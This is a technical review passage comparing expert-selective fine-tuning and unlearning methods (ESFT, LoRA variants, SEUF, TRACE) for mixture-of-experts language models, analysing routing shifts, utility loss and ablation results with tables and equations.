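In two controls, Wang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts, and the models averaged about 46.6 and 45.8 on the tasks, above LoRA's 44.9. Training random experts therefore produced most of ESFT's improvement, and choosing experts well explains only part of its lead over LoRA.

Wang and colleagues also varied which other parts of the model they trained. In the table below, "selected experts" are routed experts they chose by frequency.

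| Parts trained | Parameters trained | Task average | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts (ESFT) | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Selected and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Selected and shared experts, router, attention, embeddings | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Shared experts only | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Shared experts, router, attention, embeddings | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
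| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the selected experts should have priority, because training them gave the best balance of task performance and general ability. But training only the shared experts achieved 87% of ESFT's improvement with a third of the parameters, and general ability was almost the same. Training the shared experts also does not require identifying experts for the task.

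ESFT had a clear advantage on Cherokee translation, scoring 36.2, compared with 26.0 when only the shared experts were trained and about 22.7 when random experts were trained. On the other seven tests, its average lead over training the shared experts was only 0.9 points. The choice of experts may matter most when a task uses text unlike anything else the model processes, but one language is weak evidence for that.

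These ablations suggest that a model can learn a skill through experts that had little to do with it beforehand, so successful training does not show that the selected experts already held related knowledge. Unlearning is harder because the edit has to affect the knowledge wherever it is already stored.

### Why do many small experts suit the method?

An expert is the smallest unit that ESFT can select. If a layer has 64 small experts, ESFT can train two or three and leave the rest frozen. If it has eight large ones, training even one means training an eighth of the layer's expert weights.

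Zhuang and colleagues applied ESFT to unlearning in three models, all with a threshold of 0.15, and reported the share of parameters it trained. The other figures in this table are calculated from the models' published sizes. Subtracting a model's active parameters from its total gives the combined size of the routed experts that a token skips, which is used to work out the size of one expert per layer.

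| Model | Routed experts per layer | One expert in every layer, as a share of the model | Share that ESFT trained | Approximate experts trained per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 1.4% | 3.13% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1.5% | 2.86% | 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 12% | 14% | 1.2 |

ESFT selected fewer experts per layer in Mixtral than in the other models, yet trained a much larger share of its parameters, about 6.5 billion compared with 0.45 billion in each of the smaller models. Changing the threshold could not reduce this number much, because ESFT was already selecting close to the minimum of one expert per layer in Mixtral.

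Large experts also process more unrelated text. If routing is even, each of Mixtral's experts receives a quarter of all tokens, while an expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite receives about 9%. Training one of Mixtral's experts for a task therefore affects far more text from other tasks.

To test the effect of expert size, Wang and colleagues simulated larger experts by grouping DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts in twos or fours, putting those that the router often picked together in the same group. All the experts in a group shared their average score, and the router selected whole groups, so that each token still used an eighth of the experts. As the groups grew, ESFT had to train more experts, and its maths results fell more steeply than those of full fine-tuning.

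The researchers acknowledge that the simulation is limited because no pair of models existed that differed only in expert size. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had learned to combine its experts freely, and grouping them prevented this. Some of the decline may come from this disruption, although the grouping also applied to full fine-tuning. A model trained with large experts from the start might respond differently.

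### Adapters on selected experts

Most later methods keep the selection step but give the chosen experts LoRA adapters instead of training their full weights. Their results are therefore evidence about the choice of experts, but not about ESFT's full-weight training. The two approaches are easy to confuse, and *MoE²-LoRA* (2026) incorrectly describes ESFT as applying LoRA to the selected experts.

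In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) put LoRA adapters on only the quarter of experts that the router used most in each layer. Across two models and three tasks, the results stayed within one percentage point of applying LoRA to every expert, with 70% to 73% fewer trained parameters and up to half the training time saved. Training the same number of randomly chosen experts gave results about 2.5 points worse. Varying the number of experts by layer brought no improvement over using the same number in every layer, which suggests that ESFT's cumulative threshold may be more elaborate than necessary.

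Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *HELLoRA* that adapting fewer experts could even improve the result. They counted how often the router chose each expert during a short training run on 10% of the data, then restarted training with adapters on the most-used experts, the router and the attention weights. The table compares this method with LoRA on every expert, averaging over ten runs.

| Model | Experts with adapters, per layer | Trained parameters relative to LoRA | Maths, LoRA | Maths, busiest experts | Code, LoRA | Code, busiest experts |
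|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 16% | 26.4 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 30% | 67.7 | 68.3 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 12 of 64 | 23% | 35.2 | 35.5 | 27.9 | 31.2 |

The maths differences for Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE are smaller than the variation between runs. The other differences are larger, including Mixtral's gain of almost five points on code. Mixtral's large experts reduced the saving in parameters, but the method still worked.

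Wei and colleagues suggest that rarely used experts receive too few of the task's tokens to learn from, so training them mostly adds noise and damages what they learned earlier. Their control experiment gives this explanation some support. On maths in OLMoE, adapters on eight random experts did slightly better than adapters on all 64, and adapters on the busiest experts did better still.

### Has the advantage over LoRA held?

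The savings in training have held, but the advantage in accuracy has not done so consistently. The clearest negative result is in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They tested three newer models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), on maths and on the same household commands Wang and colleagues used. For each method they tried several learning rates, with three runs at each, and kept the rate that gave the best task score.

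Their comparison also bears on an argument for concentrating adapters on a few experts. *ACE* (2026) points out that if a layer has a fixed budget of $\mathcal{B}$ adapter parameters and divides it evenly among $E$ experts, each adapter has rank

$$r_e = \frac{\mathcal{B}}{E\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the expert's weight matrix. More experts mean weaker adapters. In a layer with 128 experts, the budget that gives eight of them rank 32 gives all of them only rank 2. On this reasoning, small experts are a drawback for LoRA on every expert, and selecting a few should help.

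Li and colleagues compared adapting every expert with adapting only a few, using the same number of adapter parameters, and adapting every expert scored higher on average. Rank-2 adapters on every expert averaged 69.1% across the three models and two tasks, while rank-32 adapters on eight selected experts averaged 64.8%. (For GPT-OSS, which has 32 experts per layer, they used rank 16 on four experts to match the parameter count.) Rank-1 adapters on every expert, with half as many parameters, still reached 68.5%.

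The broad version at rank 1 also did little harm to other abilities. It raised the average score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.8 points and lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 1.4. Wang and colleagues' LoRA lost much more general ability, which may have depended on where they placed the adapters and how they trained them.

Two differences might explain why selection did worse here than in the studies by Manzoni and by Wei and colleagues. First, Li and colleagues adapted only 6% of the experts in two of their models and 12.5% in the third, compared with 12.5% to 25% in the other two studies. Second, Li and colleagues' selection method, DAS-LoRA, compares the router's behaviour on task data with its behaviour on reference data. An expert can stand out in this comparison even if it processes few of the task's tokens, in which case it would have little chance to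 learn.

The study does support training experts rather than other parts of the model. In a separate comparison at similar budgets, adapters alongside the experts averaged 68.6%, compared with 61.7% for adapters on the attention weights. The study also found that the loss used in pretraining to spread tokens evenly across experts can interfere with learning a task. At its strongest setting, it lowered the average from 68.5% to 58.6%.

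Li and colleagues did not test the original form of ESFT, which uses full-weight training. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports results under the name ESFT for four models, including GPT-OSS, but the method it describes passes gradients through whichever experts the router picks for each token. The original method chooses a fixed set of experts for the task beforehand, so these scores do not establish whether doing so can teach a skill.

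*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test of full-weight training. The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which processes images as well as text, on maths, medical and satellite-image questions in turn. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of giving it answers to imitate.

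Their selection method, ExpertLens, needs no task data. It multiplies an expert's router row $w_i$ by the matrix $U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for each word:

$$z_i = U w_i$$

The highest values in $z_i$ correspond to the words whose vectors best match the expert's row. ExpertLens then uses the model to check whether each of the top ten words belongs to the subject, and selects the expert if at least nine do. This method scored 56.5% on average, about the same as the 56.0% from choosing the same number of experts by frequency.

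Marsili and colleagues trained the selected experts together with the router, the attention projections and the output layer. This covered 22% to 47% of the model's parameters, a much larger share than ESFT usually trains.

| Trained weights | Maths | Medical | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Selected experts and common weights | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
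| Random experts and common weights | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

Training only the selected experts matched full fine-tuning and beat LoRA in all three subjects. It was four times as fast as full fine-tuning and 2.9 times as fast as LoRA. But as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training randomly chosen experts did at least as well as LoRA. In maths and satellite images, it achieved more than half of the selected experts' lead over LoRA, so much of that lead again came from something other than the choice of experts.

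Training the common weights as well was essential. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts, as ESFT does, gave 52.2% in maths, 49.4% in medicine and 48.7% on satellite images, all below LoRA's scores in the main experiment. Training the router too raised the maths score to 63.4%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training the router, attention weights and embeddings along with the experts added only about one point. The two studies differ in model, data and training method, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but it isn't safe to assume that freezing the router does not lower scores.

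## Why does ordinary unlearning send queries to other experts?

Unlearning methods designed for dense models can badly damage a mixture-of-experts model. Zhuang and colleagues found this in the pilot study that led to SEUF. They applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and two dense models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They let each method change every parameter and kept its best result after tuning. Most of the mixture-of-experts results showed less forgetting and a larger loss of utility than the dense results.

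| Method | WMDP accuracy, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9% | 59.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 39.3% |
| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 45.4% |

Gradient ascent removed about three-quarters of Qwen1.5-MoE's above-chance performance on MMLU. NPO appears less damaging partly because it removed less of the targeted knowledge. When Xie and colleagues ran NPO on the same model until WMDP accuracy was close to chance, utility fell to 24.8%. They also confirmed that utility drops sharply under gradient ascent, from 59.5% to 32.2%. In both studies, gradient difference left Qwen1.5-MoE with lower utility than gradient ascent did, even though only gradient difference trains on a retain set.

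The comparison with dense models is weaker evidence because it covers two models of each kind, which differ in developer, size and training data as well as architecture. Qwen built Qwen1.5-MoE from a dense model, and testing that dense model too would have isolated the effect of architecture better.

Zhuang and colleagues then checked whether training fewer parts of the model would prevent the damage. They repeated gradient ascent on the routers alone and on the experts alone. (Their starting score for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is slightly lower in this comparison.)

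| Parts trained | WMDP accuracy, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility, Qwen1.5-MoE | WMDP accuracy, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Utility, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Experts and routers | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

Neither restriction helped much. Training only the routers left every expert unchanged, yet it lowered WMDP accuracy to about chance and destroyed most of the model's general ability.

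### Two ways to lower the forget loss

Training can lower the forget loss by changing the experts or by sending the forget text to different ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that rerouting is easier because one linear map controls the routing to every expert in the layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this map has 262,144 weights (128 rows of 2,048), which determine which 8 of the layer's 128 experts run.

The selection step itself provides no gradient, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the same experts selected. But the scores also set how much weight each selected expert gets, and training can adjust that gradually. With renormalised weights, the layer's formula gives

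$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = g_i \; \nabla_h \ell \cdot \Big( E_i(u) - \sum_{j \in S} g_j E_j(u) \Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on a forget-set token and $\nabla_h \ell$ is its gradient with respect to the layer's output. If expert $i$ helps predict the token more than the weighted average of the selected experts does, this quantity is negative. Gradient ascent then lowers the expert's score. After enough steps, the score drops below that of an expert outside the selection, and the router switches to that one. The experts that help most with the forget text therefore tend to lose their places.

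The four-expert example from the first section shows that a small change to the router can replace one of the chosen experts. For the token $(1, 2)$, expert 3 scored 2, expert 1 scored 1, and expert 4 scored 0, so the router chose experts 3 and 1. Changing the two numbers in expert 1's row from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.79, -0.42)$ lowers its score to −0.05, so expert 4's output replaces expert 1's.

The same row also scores every other token. Suppose a token from ordinary text has the vector $(2, 3)$. It originally went to experts 3 and 1, which scored 3 and 2, while expert 4 scored 1. After the change, expert 1 scores only 0.32, so the token now goes to experts 3 and 4.

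Once the router stops sending forget-set tokens to an expert, those tokens no longer change its weights. Unlearning updates the replacement experts instead. Zhuang and colleagues argue that these experts hold little of the target knowledge, so training them to forget it mainly destroys other abilities. Utility then falls, while the original experts miss much of the training and may retain the knowledge.

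There is only weak evidence that the route is easier to change than the experts. Zhu and colleagues say that the forget loss produces larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, but they give no figures. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so larger gradients may not produce larger changes. A better reason, shown in the example, is that a small change to a router can replace an expert's entire output.

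### How far do the selections move?

Zhuang and colleagues tracked the shift on the forget set by comparing the experts that the original model selected with those that the unlearned model selected at several stages of gradient ascent. The overlap, averaged over all layers, fell steadily as unlearning went on. It also fell when they kept the routers' weights fixed.

Zhu and colleagues use a related measure called routing stability. For a set $Q$ of texts, the stability of layer $l$ is

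$$RS_l = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \frac{\left| S_l^{\text{pre}}(x) \cap S_l^{\text{post}}(x) \right|}{\left| S_l^{\text{pre}}(x) \cup S_l^{\text{post}}(x) \right|}$$

where $S_l^{\text{pre}}(x)$ and $S_l^{\text{post}}(x)$ are the experts selected before and after unlearning. A value of 1 means that every selection stayed the same, and 0 means that none did.

Suppose the router picks experts 1 to 8 for a token before unlearning and experts 6 to 13 afterwards. Three experts appear in both selections and 13 appear in at least one, so the stability is 3/13, or 0.23. Stability drops quickly at first because each replacement removes a shared expert and adds a new one to the total.

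| Experts kept, out of 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing stability | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues measured a stability of 0.21 in Qwen3-30B-A3B after using gradient difference to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. This is slightly below the value in the worked example, so the router kept fewer than three of its eight original choices on average. Choosing eight of the 128 experts at random would give a stability of about 0.03.

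They tested three other methods, including a variant of gradient difference that keeps the model's output probabilities on retained text close to the original. They trained with each method until forget accuracy reached about the same level, although it stalled at 33% with NPO. Utility before unlearning was about 70%.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26% | 32% | 0.21 |
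| Variant that preserves output probabilities | 28% | 35% | 0.42 |
| NPO | 33% | 48% | 0.45 |
| RMU | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |

These stability figures come from the retain set, so they show that the router sends ordinary text to different experts, which is collateral damage. They don't show where it sends questions about the removed knowledge. A router could redirect every forget-set query and still have a stability of 1 on retained text. The evidence that the router also redirects forget-set text comes from Zhuang and colleagues' measurements.

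Routing stability also counts all selected experts equally. Losing an expert that supplied 2% of the layer's routed output lowers the score as much as losing one that supplied half. Experts near the cut-off are the easiest to displace and usually have the smallest weights, so a low score can overstate how much the computation has changed.

### Why doesn't freezing the router help?

If unlearning works by changing the router, freezing the router's weights looks like an easy solution. But, as with ESFT's frozen routers, training experts in earlier layers still alters the vectors that reach it. Write $\Theta$ for all of a router's rows together, $\Delta\Theta$ for the change in its weights, and $\Delta u$ for the change in its input. The new scores are

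$$(\Theta + \Delta\Theta)(u + \Delta u) = \Theta u + \Delta\Theta\, u + \Theta\, \Delta u + \Delta\Theta\, \Delta u$$

Freezing the router sets $\Delta\Theta$ to zero, which leaves $\Theta u + \Theta\,\Delta u$, so the scores still change whenever $\Delta u$ is not zero. In the four-expert example, suppose training changes an expert in an earlier layer so that the token arrives as $(2, 1)$ instead of $(1, 2)$. The unchanged router now gives expert 4 a score of 3 and expert 1 a score of 2, so expert 4 replaces expert 3.

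If only the experts are trained, the first mixture-of-experts layer still selects the same experts for a given text, because nothing before them has changed. Later layers receive different inputs, which can change the experts they select and, in turn, the inputs to the layers that follow.

Zhu and colleagues tested RMU with a frozen router on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Forget accuracy was 26% with or without freezing. Freezing raised routing stability from 0.43 to 0.57, or roughly one more original expert kept out of eight, but utility fell from 35% to 32%. The experts-only run in the pilot study gave a similar result with gradient ascent on smaller models.

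RMU is an awkward test of whether the router acts as a shortcut. It computes its loss from the activations at a chosen layer, so routers after that layer receive no training signal from it. They can select different experts only because their inputs change, and the new selections cannot lower the loss. Much of the shift in expert selection under RMU may therefore be a side effect of distorting the activations, and freezing the routers could not prevent that part.

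### Does the shift cause the loss of utility?

Researchers have shown that expert selections change during unlearning and that utility falls. They have only inferred that the change in selections causes the fall in utility, and they disagree about how it would do so. Zhuang and colleagues blame damage to experts that should not have been involved in unlearning. Zhu and colleagues put more weight on misrouting, in which ordinary text reaches experts less suited to it.

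Misrouting alone can reduce utility. The routers-only run changed no experts, yet Qwen1.5-MoE's utility fell to 29.8%. Zhu and colleagues repaired Qwen3-30B-A3B after RMU by adjusting only the routers, leaving the experts as unlearning had changed them. Utility rose from 35% to 66%, while forget accuracy was 28%, so most of that model's lost utility was recoverable without repairing any expert.

A more direct test would be to run the unlearned model on MMLU while forcing it to use its original expert selections. Any utility this restored would have been lost to misrouting, and the remaining loss would be due to changed weights. Zhu and colleagues force the original selections, but on forget-set questions, to see whether the removed knowledge comes back.

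Routing stability alone does not determine utility. Routing was twice as stable under RMU as under gradient difference, but utility was only three points higher. Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment that penalised changes to the router. Training one expert gave a stability of 0.89 and a utility of 58%, while training all of them gave 0.88 and 47%, so changes to the experts evidently matter too.

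Another explanation, which does not require a shift in routing, is Xie and colleagues' point that the retain loss barely protects experts the retain set rarely uses. They applied gradient difference only to the experts that the forget set used unusually often, with no term to hold the routing in place. Utility was 57.3% on Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 23.0% when they trained the whole model, and 53.4% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 37.2%. Forget accuracy was close to chance in both restricted runs.

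The choice of retain text also mattered. Xie and colleagues used general Wikipedia text in their main experiments. When they replaced it with biology and cybersecurity text, which follows routes closer to those of the forget set, ordinary gradient difference performed about as well as their full method. This fits their account but does not rule out the shift as a cause. Training fewer experts also disturbs the inputs to later routers less, and retain text that uses the same routes as the forget set could help keep those routes stable.

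In a small test of the same question, SEUF removed the loss term that keeps its target expert selected. After unlearning knowledge of famous people, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's utility was only slightly lower without the term (54.4%) than with it (54.9%). Routing may have shifted little even without the term because only one expert was being trained.

*From Facts to Personas* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-playing models, also attributes the damage from unlearning to misrouting, though its evidence is less relevant to large mixture-of-experts models. Zeng and colleagues added three small LoRA experts to dense models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them to imitate 15 characters. Using gradient difference to remove two characters changed the expert selections for the other 13 and made the model worse at imitating them. But before unlearning, forcing the model to use any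 one of its three experts had barely affected its scores, so choosing the wrong expert should have done little harm. Changes inside the experts are a more likely cause in this case, and Zeng and colleagues found that the experts' internal features for the retained characters had changed substantially.

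## How many experts must be unlearned?

The two main methods of expert-targeted unlearning differ in how many experts they train. SEUF trains a single expert in the whole model, and Zhuang and colleagues report that training more makes the outcome worse. TRACE trains every expert that the forget set activates unusually often, and Xie and colleagues report that it preserves more utility than SEUF. Much of the disagreement could come from how each team ran the methods.

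### How SEUF edits one expert

SEUF's target is the expert with the highest affinity score on the forget set. The method trains only that expert and the router in its layer, and freezes everything else. The training can use any of the four base methods, with one added term called the anchor loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r) + \alpha \, L_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - a_i)^2$$

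Here $g_i$ is the weight the router gives expert $i$ in the target layer, $a_i$ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for every other expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The anchor loss is zero only if the router gives the target expert all the weight.

In the four-expert example from the first section, suppose expert 3 is the target. Its renormalised weight is 0.731 and expert 1's is 0.269, so the anchor loss is $0.269^2 + 0.269^2 = 0.14$. If training pushed expert 3 out of the selection, experts 1 and 4 would have weights 0.731 and 0.269, and the anchor loss would rise to $1 + 0.731^2 + 0.269^2 = 1.61$. The anchor loss therefore penalises lowering the forget loss by dropping the target.

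Freezing the router would prevent this shift. SEUF trains nothing before the target layer, so for any given text a frozen router would receive the same vectors and choose the same experts as before. The target expert can stop being selected only because SEUF also trains the router. This may be why the strength of the anchor loss hardly matters. Removing the loss barely lowered utility in the RWKU test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite described earlier, and Zhuang and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 or 1,000 changed utility by less than 0.2 points. The forget score was zero every time. Layers after the target can still select different experts, and the anchor loss does not act on them.

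### Results with one expert

The table compares the results of applying each base method to all the weights and using it inside SEUF. Before unlearning, utility was 59.8% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 55.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Base method (all weights → SEUF) | WMDP accuracy, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility after WMDP, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility after WMDP, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Utility after RWKU, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility after RWKU, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
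|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% → 29.9% | 33.9% → 50.1% | 31.5% → 51.0% | 48.5% → 57.1% | 52.0% → 54.9% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% → 24.5% | 29.7% → 53.0% | 39.3% → 49.0% | 53.0% → 59.9% | 35.0% → 52.5% |
| NPO | 34.5% → 32.0% | 46.1% → 54.7% | 47.0% → 47.9% | 37.2% → 54.3% | 53.9% → 54.8% |
| RMU | 26.1% → 25.4% | 35.6% → 53.5% | 45.4% → 54.2% | 24.2% → 59.8% | 51.1% → 53.9% |

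SEUF preserved more utility in all 16 comparisons, by 0.9 to 35.6 points. The largest gain is the source of the 35% improvement that Zhuang and colleagues report in their abstract. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, some of the preserved utility may reflect weaker forgetting. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 28.6% when used inside SEUF and to 25.3% when applied to all the weights, and the model's accuracy before unlearning was only 13 points above chance.

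Another team, Zhu and colleagues, reproduced the basic result using SEUF with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE. They measured a utility of 53%, almost the same as the original figure. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, at similar forget accuracy, SEUF raised utility from 32% to 44% with gradient difference, from 48% to 53% with NPO and from 35% to 58% with RMU.

Training few weights does not fully explain these gains. On Mixtral 8x7B, Zhuang and colleagues compared SEUF, which trained 0.41% of the parameters, with LoRA applied in every layer, which trained 0.26%. Both used gradient ascent. Both reduced WMDP accuracy from 52.3% to about 26%, but utility fell from 68.9% to 26.0% with LoRA and only to 63.6% with SEUF. LoRA's changes affect every token in every layer, while SEUF directly affects only the tokens routed to one expert.

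### Does adding experts make it worse?

Zhuang and colleagues repeated gradient ascent with more than one target expert. They chose the highest-affinity experts from either a single layer or different layers. In one version, they targeted the top expert and four shared experts. The table gives utility after unlearning.

| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU |
|---|---|---|
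| Top expert | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Top three in one layer | – | 37.0% |
| Top six in one layer | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Top three across layers | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| Top six across layers | 25.7% | 38.7% |
| Top expert and four shared experts | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Unlearning only one expert gave the best result on both models. The team describes all of these runs as having the same forget score, about 25%, but the scores match only loosely. The utility figures for the top expert are the same as in the main results, where the forget score was 27.0% on WMDP and 0.6% on RWKU.

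The poor result with shared experts makes sense because they process every token, so unlearning them affects all text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has only two shared experts per layer, and the paper does not explain where the other two came from.

For the routed experts, Zhuang and colleagues blame interference between gradients. They write the total update as a weighted sum over the set $E$ of target experts:

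$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$$

Unlearning one expert changes the model only slightly. They argue that when unlearning targets several experts in the same layer, the updates partly cancel and cause moderate disruption. Experts in different layers contribute to different stages of processing, so training them together destabilises the whole model.

This explanation has several problems. Experts do not share weights, so their updates cannot cancel in the weights, only in their combined effect on the layer's output. If the explanation were correct, spreading the targets across layers should also do more harm than keeping them in one layer. That happened on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the reverse happened on Qwen1.5-MoE, with 38.7% for six experts across layers and 25.7% for six in one layer. The paper includes no gradient measurements, which could settle the matter.

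A stronger objection comes from the same paper's tests of ESFT, a fine-tuning method that selects experts in every layer. As a baseline, Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the experts ESFT selected. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this meant training about two experts in each of 26 layers, or roughly 50 in total. Utility was 51.1% at a forget accuracy of 27.4%, close to SEUF's 51.0% at 27.0%. Training about 50 experts therefore did far less harm than training six, with the same model, test and base method.

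| Model and test | Forget score, SEUF | Utility, SEUF | Forget score, ESFT | Utility, ESFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 29.9% | 50.1% | 31.5% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 27.0% | 51.0% | 27.4% | 51.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, WMDP | 26.1% | 63.6% | 25.7% | 63.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, RWKU | 4.6% | 67.1% | 5.4% | 67.4% |

On WMDP, ESFT was clearly worse than SEUF only on Qwen1.5-MoE. On RWKU, it left lower utility than SEUF on both smaller models (44.3% versus 57.1% on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 50.0% versus 54.9% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite). But SEUF with three or six experts left at most 42.2% utility in the same test where ESFT left 44.3%. Something other than the number of experts therefore seems to have caused much of the damage in SEUF's multi-expert runs.

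The anchor loss is a possible cause. If a layer has six target experts, the loss pushes the router to give each of them a weight of 1, but the weights in a layer add up to at most 1. The closest the router can get is one-sixth for each target and zero for the other experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, so the anchor loss would push every token it covers through the same six. If the six targets were in different layers, it would push each of those layers towards relying on a single expert. ESFT does not change the routers and has no anchor loss. Running SEUF on several experts without the anchor loss, or with frozen routers, would separate the effect of the anchor loss from that of the number of experts, but the SEUF paper does not report this experiment.

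Gradient ascent is also a severe test of adding experts to the set being unlearned, because it has no retain loss to protect each added expert's other functions.

### Why a retain loss can miss the experts that need it

The gradient formula that Xie and colleagues use to justify selecting experts by frequency also shows why a retain loss protects some experts much more than others. To derive it, write gradient difference as an average over tokens. With $N_f$ tokens in the forget set, $N_r$ in the retain set and $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, the objective is

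$$L = -\frac{1}{N_f} \sum_{t \in D_f} \ell_t + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_{t \in D_r} \ell_t$$

Now take the gradient with respect to $W_i$, the weights of expert $i$. Tokens that do not pass through the expert contribute nothing, so the sums keep only the tokens whose selection $S_t$ includes it:

$$\nabla_{W_i} L = -\frac{1}{N_f} \sum_{t \in D_f} \mathbf{1}[i \in S_t] \, \nabla_{W_i} \ell_t + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_{t \in D_r} \mathbf{1}[i \in S_t] \, \nabla_{W_i} \ell_t$$

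Suppose $n_f$ forget-set tokens select the expert and their average gradient is $\bar{g}_i^{\,\text{forget}}$. The first sum is then $n_f \, \bar{g}_i^{\,\text{forget}}$. Dividing by $N_f$ turns the count into $n_f / N_f$, which is the expert's activation frequency on the forget set. The same step for the retain set gives

$$\nabla_{W_i} L = -f_i^{\text{forget}} \, \bar{g}_i^{\,\text{forget}} + \lambda \, f_i^{\text{retain}} \, \bar{g}_i^{\,\text{retain}}$$

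For simplicity, the derivation ignores an expert's effect on later tokens that are not routed to it. Attention carries the expert's output forward, so processing one token can also affect the loss on those later tokens. Crediting these effects to the token that the expert processed gives a formula of the same form.

Suppose an expert has a frequency of 0.30 on the forget set and 0.05 on the retain set. If the two average gradients are equally large and $\lambda = 1$, the forget pressure is 0.30 and the retain pressure is 0.05, a ratio of 6 to 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 would balance them for this expert, but it would also multiply the retain pressure on every other expert by 6.

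| Frequency on forget set | Frequency on retain set | Forget to retain pressure, $\lambda = 1$ | Forget to retain pressure, $\lambda = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 36 |

No single value of $\lambda$ suits all three experts. In practice, the average gradients will differ in size. The original model already predicts ordinary text fairly well, so the retain gradient starts small and grows as the expert gets worse at that text. An expert with a low retain frequency has to get much worse before the retain loss counteracts the change with the same force.

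### How TRACE adjusts the retain loss

TRACE selects the experts whose frequency on the forget set is an outlier across the whole model, and trains only those. This removes much of the difficulty with $\lambda$, because experts like the one in the last row of the table are frozen. TRACE also gives some retain tokens more weight in the loss, to address the differences that remain among the selected experts.

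Each retain token gets a weight $\omega_t$ of at least 1. TRACE chooses the weights so that each selected expert's weighted frequency on the retain set comes close to its frequency on the forget set:

$$\min_{\omega_t \geq 1} \; \sum_{i \in E} \left( \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_{t \in D_r} \omega_t \, \mathbf{1}[i \in S_t] - f_i^{\text{forget}} \right)^2 + \gamma \sum_{t \in D_r} (\omega_t - 1)^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the second term holds the weights near 1. The retain loss then weights each token by $\omega_t$. TRACE solves this problem again for each training batch, which added about 5% to the training time in one experiment.

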